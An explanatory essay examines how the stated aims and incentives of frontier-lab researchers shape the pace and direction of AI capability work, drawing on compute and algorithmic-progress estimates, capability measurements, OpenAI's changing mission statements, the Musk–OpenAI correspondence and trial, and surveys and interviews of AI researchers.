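# How the stated goals and incentives of AI researchers affect the pace and direction of capability work

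## What is capability work, and what could make it go faster or slower?

Capability work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems able to do more, such as write longer programs or work for days without help. Safety work is meant to make the same systems less dangerous or better understood. Most of the capability work that extends what the best AI systems can do happens at a few frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train models among the most capable of their time. Many people at these companies say the technology could do enormous harm, but they continue to build it. How far their goals and incentives explain the pace of the work is disputed.

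A stated goal is an aim that a researcher or company declares in public or in a founding document. For example, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. An incentive is a reward or penalty that makes one course of action more attractive than another, whatever the person's stated goal. Labs mostly keep the size of their training runs secret, for example, because rivals could use the figure, and that reason applies whether or not a manager is sincere.

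Pace is how fast measured capability rises over time. Direction is which capabilities and methods receive people, money and computing power. For example, the labs have chosen to invest heavily in mathematics and programming since 2024. A lab could change either one without changing the other.

### The inputs, and who decides about them

Computing power ("compute") is the easiest input to count, usually in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of a training run. People at each lab decide how much compute to buy and how to divide it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives illustrative figures for a hypothetical lab that uses 66% of its compute for capability research. Under pacing, a deliberate limit on how fast capabilities advance, that share drops to 20% and serving customers takes 51%.

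Better algorithms let a lab get more capability from the same hardware. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, explains the usual way to measure this. If a new method reaches a given level of capability with a third of the compute previously needed, the efficiency gain is 3. "Effective compute" is that gain multiplied by the compute used. Researchers choose which ideas to test, and most of those choices never become public.

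Data is the third input, and the same Epoch AI essay suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data. Labs filter web text, generate synthetic text and train small models on the outputs of large ones. DistilBERT, an early example of the last technique, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for about 3% of the compute. The choice of which tasks the expensive new data will cover also affects the direction of capability work.

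Then there are skilled people and, increasingly, AI systems doing the same jobs. Labour and compute depend on each other, because an idea is worth little until someone runs the experiment. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows a simple model of this from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

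Quadruple the labour alone and progress roughly doubles (4 to the power 0.55 is about 2.1). Quadruple both and it quadruples.

The model matters for a current argument about AI labour. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that progress was running at about twice its earlier rate and attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI itself. Tadepalli objects that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments, and that AI's share falls below half once those purchases are counted. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a feedback loop in which more capable models supply more research labour, which adds to total research effort and so yields more capable models. He thinks the doubling rules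 out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute will stall this loop, but that a shortage could still stall it later.

Also, speeding up one kind of labour speeds up overall progress by less. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that AI made engineering at the leading labs 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the labour and progress depends on more than labour.

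### Algorithms or compute?

If progress came almost entirely from bigger machines, the motives of individual researchers would matter less than investors' willingness to pay. This is why people want to know how much of the progress is due to bigger machines.

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. On the same day, his co-founder Sam McCandlish published a supporting figure showing that most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than outsiders had assumed. McCandlish still called compute an important foundation of AI research, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

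Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. For 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they regressed scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark, against training compute, release period and developer. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance. The compute behind the top model grew about 5,000-fold over the period (3.7 orders of magnitude), while methods shared across the field made training only 7.5 times as efficient (0.9 orders of magnitude).

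Much of this disagreement seems to come from differences in the period covered and in how compute is counted. The dataset ends with GPT-4.5 at the top, a model that OpenAI had improved mainly by making it larger. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute from a model's size and the amount of text it trained on. This leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, and much of the next round of gains came from that stage. Kaplan is talking about the later period, and he can see training records that outsiders can't, although he is also describing his own company's work.

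Estimates of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that reaching a fixed capability takes about six times less training compute each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects figures closer to three or four. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16 to 60, but it measures how quickly the least training compute needed falls once a capability level has already been reached. The Epoch AI essay on software progress finds published estimates from 1.1 to 300. Its author settles on 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and warns that this number might change from day to day.

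A deeper problem is that the two inputs don't separate cleanly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to the scale of recent large models gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold from a decade of improvements, nearly all of it from the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and training data. The experiments stop about five orders of magnitude short of that scale, so this total should be treated with caution. If the pattern holds, a lab that only buys more machines also gets a larger benefit from old ideas, and the statistics count that extra gain as algorithmic progress.

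### How to tell whether it is speeding up

Researchers measure pace in three main ways, and the results don't always agree.

One is to combine many benchmarks into a single index. Single tests wear out as models approach full marks, so statisticians place models and questions on a common scale. In the mathematics index that Epoch AI built for *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

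$$\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

where θ is the model's ability, *b* the question's difficulty, *a* how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ a function that turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Fitting all the answers at once gives every model a score, even if no two models sat the same tests.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the broader Epoch Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. In the April 2026 study, three of the four measures accelerated, all of them concentrated in mathematics and programming, where labs had aimed their training and where a computer can mark the answer. But the fourth, a test that allows models only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, showed no visible acceleration. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*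 that nobody has a scale on which each added point means the same amount of improvement, the way each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. The near-doubling in the index's growth rate is therefore only a loose measure of how much AI progress sped up.

METR's alternative measure, the time horizon, is easier to picture. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed people on a set of tasks and defined a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. By March 2026, few of the tasks were long enough to test the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities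 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that measurement is becoming more difficult. The time horizon also leaves out most work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

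The third measure, pretraining loss, comes from inside the labs. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss, like the closely related perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the company's figures in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed using such numbers to set common limits on development. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

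Loss does not reflect anything that happens after pretraining, which is a large omission. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports from Kaplan's article that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though its products improved a great deal. Loss curves from different labs also can't be compared directly, because each lab uses its own test data and cuts text into pieces of a different size.

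### Three explanations of the pace

People decide how much compute to buy, which ideas to try and what data to commission. There are three rival explanations of what motivates them, and each makes different predictions.

*Declared aims drive the work.* On this view, researchers build powerful AI for the reasons they give, such as curing disease or making a dangerous period safer, and they choose employers and projects that serve those aims. If so, we should expect labs with different founding aims to differ in pace and direction even when their funding and rivals are similar. We should also expect researchers who become convinced that the work is dangerous to move to other work. Above all, we should expect a company that professes caution to slow down even when it has a lot to lose by doing so, since almost any company will slow down when it has little to lose.

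*Incentives drive capability work, whatever goals researchers state.* Pay, prestige, investors and the fear of falling behind set the pace, and formal models describe how rivalry alone could set it. If this is right, labs with opposing stated goals would end up with similar budgets and release schedules. They would change their conduct when the rewards changed, even if their mission statements stayed the same, and would keep promises for about as long as doing so was easy.

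*Existing trends would keep capability work going with almost anyone in charge.* Chips get cheaper, methods spread, and another team soon picks up an idea that one team drops. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person or company did not. If capability work is highly replaceable, the same advances should appear at several labs within a short time, and progress at the frontier should continue in the same direction when a leader resigns or a lab pauses.

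The evidence on inputs gives the trend explanation some support. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, the identity of the developer accounts for only 14–18% of the differences in performance. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, observes that OpenAI and Anthropic each went through a single, roughly twofold acceleration, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, and suspects that both came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which simply reached Anthropic later. If that's right, who was in charge affected the date at each lab and had much less effect on where the labs ended up. (It would also mean that METR gives AI labour too much credit.)

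But a trend in compute is made up of purchases that somebody has to approve. Many firms facing the same incentives would also produce a smooth curve, so we can't use smoothness to distinguish the trend explanation from the incentive one. A better test would be a period in which the rewards changed sharply while the technical opportunities stayed the same.

Researchers' aims can be separated from their incentives only when the two favor different actions, and such cases are fairly rare. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could accelerate other developers. Either fear of a race or a desire to win one would explain that decision. The publication of the loss curves is more informative. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position but released them anyway for the sake of shared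 safety measures, and Kaplan released Anthropic's twelve days later. This supports the aims explanation only modestly, because a lab that gives up a secret may gain a say over limits that would also bind its rivals.

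## What do AI labs say they are building, and how do such statements bring in money, staff and rivals?

Nearly every frontier lab published an aim before it had a product. The founders all expected that machines would match or exceed people, and they all wanted to influence how that happened, though their reasons differed more than their plans.

| Lab | Start | What the founders set out to build | Main reason they gave |
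|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | General learning systems ("solve intelligence") | Using them to solve other problems, above all in science |
| OpenAI | 2015 | "Digital intelligence" that benefits humanity as a whole | Keeping the technology out of a few hands |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Reliable AI systems, along with research on their risks | Safety |
| xAI | 2023 | AI that helps to explain the universe | Curiosity, and an alternative to OpenAI and Google |
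| DeepSeek | 2023 | AGI | Curiosity, and later Chinese innovation |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Safe superintelligence and no other product | Freedom from short-term commercial pressure |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2025 | "Personal superintelligence" for everyone | Individual empowerment |

The labs' stated aims have since grown more alike, and would be hard to tell apart without the company names. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) collects public statements from several labs. OpenAI wants AGI to benefit all of humanity, Google DeepMind wants AI to benefit everyone and help with humanity's biggest challenges, and Anthropic promises systems that people can rely on. Felstead, a lawyer, adds that these are private companies with an incentive to beat their competitors, whatever their stated aims.

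### How OpenAI's wording changed

Changes to OpenAI's stated mission are the easiest to follow, because an American nonprofit must describe its mission to the tax authority every year. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the filings for 2016 to 2024. At first OpenAI wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to share its plans openly. It dropped the sentence about sharing in 2018. In 2021 it proposed to develop safe AI itself, and in 2022 it added the word "safely". In the filing for 2024 it cut the statement to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, which removed the mention of safety and the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

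Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, writes that "safely" had appeared in every filing before OpenAI deleted it. In the texts she reprints, the word appears only in 2022 and 2023, though all those from before 2022 mention "safe AI technology". She also quotes OpenAI's explanation that the words changed "to serve the same goal". Alnoor Ebrahim, the nonprofit scholar who first noticed the deletion, replies that a mission without safety makes the boards harder to hold to account.

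OpenAI's founding announcement contains a smaller discrepancy. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted it the day it came out, and in that version OpenAI wanted AI spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) quotes the same words. The copy now on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015), still dated December 11, 2015, lacks "safely".

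The deleted phrases, on openness, safety and financial return, were the ones that a donor or regulator could have used against the company. But we can't infer anyone's private priorities from edits like these.

The newer statements also explain OpenAI's spending. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, writes that "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" follows from a belief in universal prosperity. Euronews (2026) reads the document as a move away from AGI and towards a wide rollout of products. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that Altman contrasts power held by a few companies with power held by the public, but omits the option of many competing providers. In June, just after OpenAI announced plans to go public, Altman and Pachocki added the goal of a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. 赵, in *OpenAI官宣IPO后，Altman发文阐述“三大目标”* on the Chinese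 financial site Wallstreetcn, called the timing a clear public-relations signal.

### The reasons for building

Lab leaders most readily say that they are building AI to cure disease and create abundance. Altman expects "widespread flourishing" on a scale that is hard to imagine today. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a 2024 essay about what AI could do for biology, neuroscience and poverty, and suggested that it might fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 or 10.

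xAI and DeepSeek give scientific curiosity as their official motive. Liang Wenfeng, who started DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund, told Chinese interviewers that curiosity about the limits of AI came before profit. He also gave a national motive, saying that China should contribute original work instead of living off other countries' innovations. American labs make the national argument too. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, list national security among the benefits of AI and call it imperative to keep building smarter systems. The idea had already come up in July 2017, when Musk sent Brockman a news story about China's AI plans. Brockman replied with a plan for a nonprofit until the end of the year, a for-profit from 2018, and then a "government project" at an unspecified date.

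The founding statements hardly mention profit, and OpenAI's founders explicitly renounced it. Private papers suggest otherwise, as we'll see below. The remaining reason, stopping a worse builder from succeeding first, has probably led to the most new labs.

### The case for speed

Some people think developing AI quickly is the moral choice, no matter who profits. In a 2023 manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths, and he called such deaths a form of murder. His firm funds AI companies, so he has money at stake, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

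Here is the arithmetic. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8.2 billion alive. Suppose that advanced AI would eventually prevent a fraction *f* of those deaths, and that a year's delay in AI pushes the cures back by a year. Suppose also that the delay lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by Δp. Counting only people now alive, the delay saves more lives than it costs if

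$$\Delta p > \frac{f \times 60\ \text{million}}{8.2\ \text{billion}} \approx 0.7\% \times f$$

If AI would prevent half of all deaths, each year of delay has to reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.37 percentage points to save more lives than it loses. This count gives deaths during the wait the same weight as deaths in a catastrophe, since both are permanent. By this measure, a smaller reduction in risk doesn't justify waiting, though safety advocates often talk as though any reduction would.

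The result depends a lot on whom we count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if future generations matter as much as we do, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Counting years of life instead of lives also gives a catastrophe more weight, because it would kill children too, while most people who die in a given year are old. This difference is smaller if the cures include one for ageing, since old people would then also have many years to lose.

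Defenders of speed also argue that waiting may not make AI any safer. Altman says that OpenAI's early worry about releasing GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was misplaced, but he credits the episode with teaching the company to release systems step by step and learn from what happens. If people learn about risks mainly by using AI, a pause delays those lessons as well as the cures. This seems like a good argument for releasing models gradually, but a weaker one for building the next model sooner, because Altman also writes that society has to adapt to each level of capability "and that requires time".

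The argument's other weak point is the link between general AI and medicine. Clinical trials and manufacturing would limit how soon cures reached patients, and a lab could work on biology without also racing to build AI that is better at programming. The argument is therefore strongest for medical work. It supports faster capability work in general only if general systems are the quickest route to cures.

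### How fear of one lab produced the next

DeepMind's own founders took the risks of AI seriously. Shane Legg, one of the three, said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. Google bought the company in 2014, and some people in California thought the purchase increased the danger.

In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a nonprofit whose researchers would get "startup-like compensation" if the project worked. His email is the first in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of correspondence made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. Musk was, if anything, more worried. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing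 him "extreme mental stress" and that it is far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. If every lab overestimates its competitors, each will work faster than its rivals' actual progress requires.

Within two years the founders feared one another. During talks about a for-profit company in September 2017, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk that his terms would give him a path to absolute control over AGI. They said they shared his fear that DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. They also admitted that they had let the prospect of financial return drive their decisions. Nine minutes later Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

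Musk left the board in February 2018 after telling the others that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google. That December he wrote, "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis," according to the index of trial emails at Tech Emails. In 2023 he founded xAI, which has since merged with his rocket company SpaceX, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

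Dario Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI over how to build AI safely and whom to trust with it, and founded Anthropic in 2021. They planned partly to push rivals towards safer practice by competing with them. Ilya Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, then left in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence. Mira Murati, OpenAI's technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab after leaving the company. OpenAI was itself founded to counter Google's power, but the success of its chatbot ChatGPT led Google to merge its two main AI groups in 2023.

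The emails need some care as evidence because Musk's lawyers and OpenAI's staff each chose some of them to embarrass the other side. Musk said that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charitable mission, and the most awkward document for OpenAI was Brockman's private journal. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes an entry from September 2017: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" That November, after he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, Brockman wrote that this would have been a lie if they turned it into a business three months later. At the trial he valued his stake at almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). He explained that a billion dollars would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile, according to Local News Matters.

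On May 18, 2026, the jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, so the court never decided whether anyone had broken a promise (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The judge accepted the finding at once and said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Fortune, 2026). Musk announced an appeal (The Free Press Journal). OpenAI's lawyers had argued throughout that he wanted to slow a competitor, which he denied.

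The chain of foundings gives some support to the explanation that founders acted on their stated aims. Several of them gave up secure positions, and none had to start a lab to be paid well. But the same papers show that money and personal control mattered within two years. It is also unclear how much these foundings sped up AI work overall. Google and Facebook were already spending far more than OpenAI could, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that had no part in these quarrels. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI founder, warned Musk in January 2018 that rivals could copy any published advance almost immediately, so a small lab that published its work might be helping Google for free.

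### How a forecast helps to make itself true

A lab that says AGI is near wants other people to act on that forecast. Sociologists have studied such forecasts since the 1990s, mostly in fields like nanotechnology and stem cells. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) argues that promises supply much of the momentum in new technology, especially while a product still needs funding and no one has shown that it is useful. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) treats expectations as part of the work itself, because they guide what people do and attract investment. Harro van Lente, a co-author of the 2006 paper, had earlier described how people start to treat something as a requirement once enough of them accept that it is possible, so that anyone not working on it has to explain why. His later review, *Navigating foresight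 in a sea of expectations*, describes technical fields as full of such informal forecasts.

A credible public forecast can help an AI lab attract resources by solving a coordination problem. A chip supplier won't expand production for a lab that may never buy, an investor won't fund a lab that can't get chips, and a gifted researcher won't join a lab that has neither money nor chips. Each would commit if the others did. The forecast leads them all to expect the same things of one another, and if enough of them act on it, the lab gets the resources that the forecast assumed.

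OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in commitments at its launch, and the number had an effect long before the money arrived. Brockman's draft announcement had mentioned $100 million, but Musk wanted a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. OpenAI later said that as a nonprofit it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, as Fortune (2024) reported. Musk had promised to cover any shortfall, though, and the announcement did state that the lab would spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years.

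OpenAI's launch announcement was also meant to recruit researchers. Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent", and the final version says that the founders hope the goal and the structure are "what matters most to the best in the field". *Elon Musk is a 'jerk' but was a 'talent magnet' for OpenAI* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Altman later said Musk had been a "talent magnet" in those years. DeepMind prepared large counteroffers, and OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 the day after the launch. Openness was also partly a way to recruit. Three weeks after OpenAI publicly promised to encourage publication, Sutskever wrote to the other founders that sharing everything was right for now "for recruitment purposes" and that it would be fine to stop later. The possibility of sharing less was not entirely secret, since Brockman planned to tell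 *Wired* that OpenAI might one day withhold dangerous work.

In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that within three years robotics should be completely solved and AI should consistently win programming competitions. He asked for 5,000 graphics processors instead of 600 and thought AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that these people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. A forecast of enormous value attracts people who want a share of it, so it pushed OpenAI towards becoming a company that could sell them shares. Two months later Altman was working on an investment with returns capped at 50 times the stake.

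Nobody had completely solved robotics by 2020. A forecast can bring in money and people, but it can't guarantee the result. The Expectations Network's *About the network* warns that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to what follows. OpenAI survived its missed forecasts because its language work went better than most people expected.

The chip industry offers the clearest earlier case. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had doubled every year and projected that this would continue for another decade. In 1975 he revised the rate to a doubling every two years. From the 1990s the industry turned the trend into a published roadmap, first American and then international, which set target dates for smaller chip features and marked the steps for which nobody yet had a solution. Making a new chip takes lenses, chemicals and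 testing machines from many firms, and each of these takes years to develop. A supplier could lose sales by finishing before its customers were ready or after they had moved on, so suppliers all aimed for the date on the roadmap. The trend continued partly because everyone had planned for it. The roadmap ended in 2016, after the physics had become harder and fewer firms could afford the next step.

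*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) says that powerful AI could be one or two years away. It relies on the scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers add computing power and training tasks. Data centres take years to plan, so builders and power companies have to act on such a forecast before they can check it. If they act on it, the lab gets its compute, the next model improves and the forecast looks sound.

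But AI forecasts differ from the chip roadmap in some important ways. Anyone can count transistors, but the labs don't agree on what AGI is. OpenAI's charter defines it as autonomous systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work", while Amodei prefers a list of abilities that begins with being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. Rival firms and their suppliers wrote the chip roadmap together, whereas an AI forecast usually comes from one company that needs money, and its competitors may see it as a threat. Chip makers also had no reason to want the trend to slow down, but several AI labs say they might want that, so an AI roadmap would also need to specify when to stop.

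### Are the warnings advertising?

A company that says its product might end civilization is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that predictions of doom and of utopia both add to the hype about AI. On this view, the warnings help companies sell shares and software, and distract from less dramatic harms that their products already cause.

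The founding emails give this claim some support. In 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool" and listed more effort on safety as one way to keep it. In June 2015 Altman was planning a public letter on AI regulation and suggested releasing it once the lab was under way, with a message about the constraints the world needs. Both founders plainly knew that caution can help their reputations.

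But in the same emails, people expressed a good deal of fear before there was any product to promote, and they did not expect the public to read it. That rules out the simplest version of the claim, that marketing staff invented the danger. Private messages can still be self-interested, though. Brockman wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" to Musk, a donor known to fear AI, while asking him for support. The September 2017 letter about dictatorship is better evidence of sincere fear, because the writers said they had been afraid to send it and Musk did cut off the money. But they were also bargaining over their own shares and control at the time.

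Warnings about AI can also be bad for business. They can frighten customers and recruits, give legislators a reason to regulate, and give opponents in court something to quote. Amodei notes that AI's opportunities have driven many political decisions since 2025 more than its risks have, yet he published a long essay on the risks. But he asks that rules be as limited as possible until there is stronger evidence of danger, so his warning may hurt Anthropic less than it first appears to. And a large company can sometimes afford to comply with regulation that a smaller rival could not.

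The best way to judge a warning is therefore to look at what the speaker could lose by giving it. A vague warning about AI in general carries almost no risk and may well bring in business. Naming a fault in a model currently on sale, or backing a rule that would bind the speaker's own company before its competitors, is much riskier. It would also help to compare what executives tell regulators with what they tell investors in the same month, and to check whether the warnings continue after they stop attracting attention.

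In November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A limit that applied to every lab would protect OpenAI from being overtaken while it waited, so the proposal is consistent with both sincere fear and self-interest. The proposal would be much harder to explain as promotion if OpenAI argued for a limit low enough to hold back a model it had already built.

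## How can researchers' motives be studied, and what have the studies found?

Founders' emails and manifestos are evidence about the motives of a few dozen powerful people. Frontier labs employ thousands of researchers who have never written a mission statement, and social scientists have mostly tried to learn what those people want by asking them. The questions are usually about beliefs, such as how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, rather than motives, which are a person's reasons for doing this work instead of something else. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% might quit, join a lab to make its models safer, or stay because the problems are interesting and the pay is good, so a survey that records only the estimate can't show what motivates them.

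Other studies look at what people wrote at work, which salaries they turned down, which values they invoke in their papers, and how much computing power they give to each kind of project. Actions are harder to fake than answers to questions, but several motives could usually explain the same action.

### What surveys ask

Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, have run the largest surveys. They ask people who have recently published at leading AI conferences for forecasts. The surveys drew responses from 352 people in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

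That range comes from the wording of the questions. One group estimated the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and its median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the chance of the same outcome happening because people couldn't control AI, and its median was 10%, even though losing control is only one way for AI to cause the outcome. Since the answers vary this much with the wording, they probably don't explain many researchers' career choices.

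Grace and colleagues also asked which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose something slower than the current speed, 27% the current speed and 38% something faster. This is a preference, so it is closer to a motive. About a third of these researchers were therefore working in a field they would rather see slow down. They may have thought their own papers made no difference to the pace, or they may have needed to publish, but we can't tell from their answers.

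Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked when we should build AGI. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 replied. Of those, 23% wanted more powerful systems as fast as possible, 28% soon but not at top speed, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never. In the industry group, which had only 18 members, 36% (five or six people) chose the fastest option. "Industry" included any engineer or researcher at any company, so the survey provides very little evidence about frontier labs.

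Respondents also rated nine statements. Most (77%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Agreeing that researchers should be concerned requires no action, and none of the nine statements covered what respondents had done about the risk in their own work.

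The survey's main finding is that people who see AI as a controllable tool tend to want AGI sooner, think the risks are overstated and know less of the safety literature. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Field concludes that safety advocates should start by explaining their concepts better. This may be right, but the correlation would look the same if people who already wanted fast progress had little reason to read the case against it. The survey did assign short readings at random, which is a good way to test whether an argument changes minds. The effect of working at a company like OpenAI can't be tested this way, because researchers can't assign people to jobs at random.

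Anthropic ran into the same difficulty when it compared its own staff with US adults in *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026). Among staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so most of the gap is about the future. Staff may know something that the public doesn't, or people who expect rapid progress may be the ones who apply to Anthropic. Staff also own shares whose value depends on their being right, which may influence what they expect. All three explanations could be true, and the survey can't separate them because it measured only what people believed, not why.

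### What researchers tell interviewers

Unlike a survey form, an interview allows follow-up questions. Vael Gates could ask them in 97 interviews with AI researchers, most of them in early 2022, before ChatGPT made AI risk a public subject. Gates laid out the standard arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic and asked for reactions. The transcripts record what researchers thought before many of them had a public position to defend. Field's nine statements come from objections that an AI model extracted from 42 of the interviews. But the transcripts are now dated, and they mostly show how people responded to arguments.

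Nathan and Hyams (2022) studied motives more directly in *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*. They held 15 interviews of 30 to 80 minutes, about half with people in AI and half with people in biotechnology. They started with their own and their colleagues' contacts, asked interviewees to suggest others, and then looked for people who would fill gaps in seniority, field and gender. Four fifths of the interviewees worked in the United States. Nathan and Hyams labelled passages of the transcripts with codes, revised the codes as they reread, and merged them into four themes. For instance, they combined several narrower codes, about scientists who saw themselves as engineers or felt a need to create, into one code for "scientist neutrality".

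The most prominent theme in the interviews was an overriding interest in understanding and building things, labelled the "engineering mindset". One senior AI researcher found policy "boring and distressing" and said he would rather not think about it at all. Another said that people like him don't care much about applications because they want to know what thinking is. A third believed that scientists enjoy discovery enough to find some reason to continue any line of research, however dangerous.

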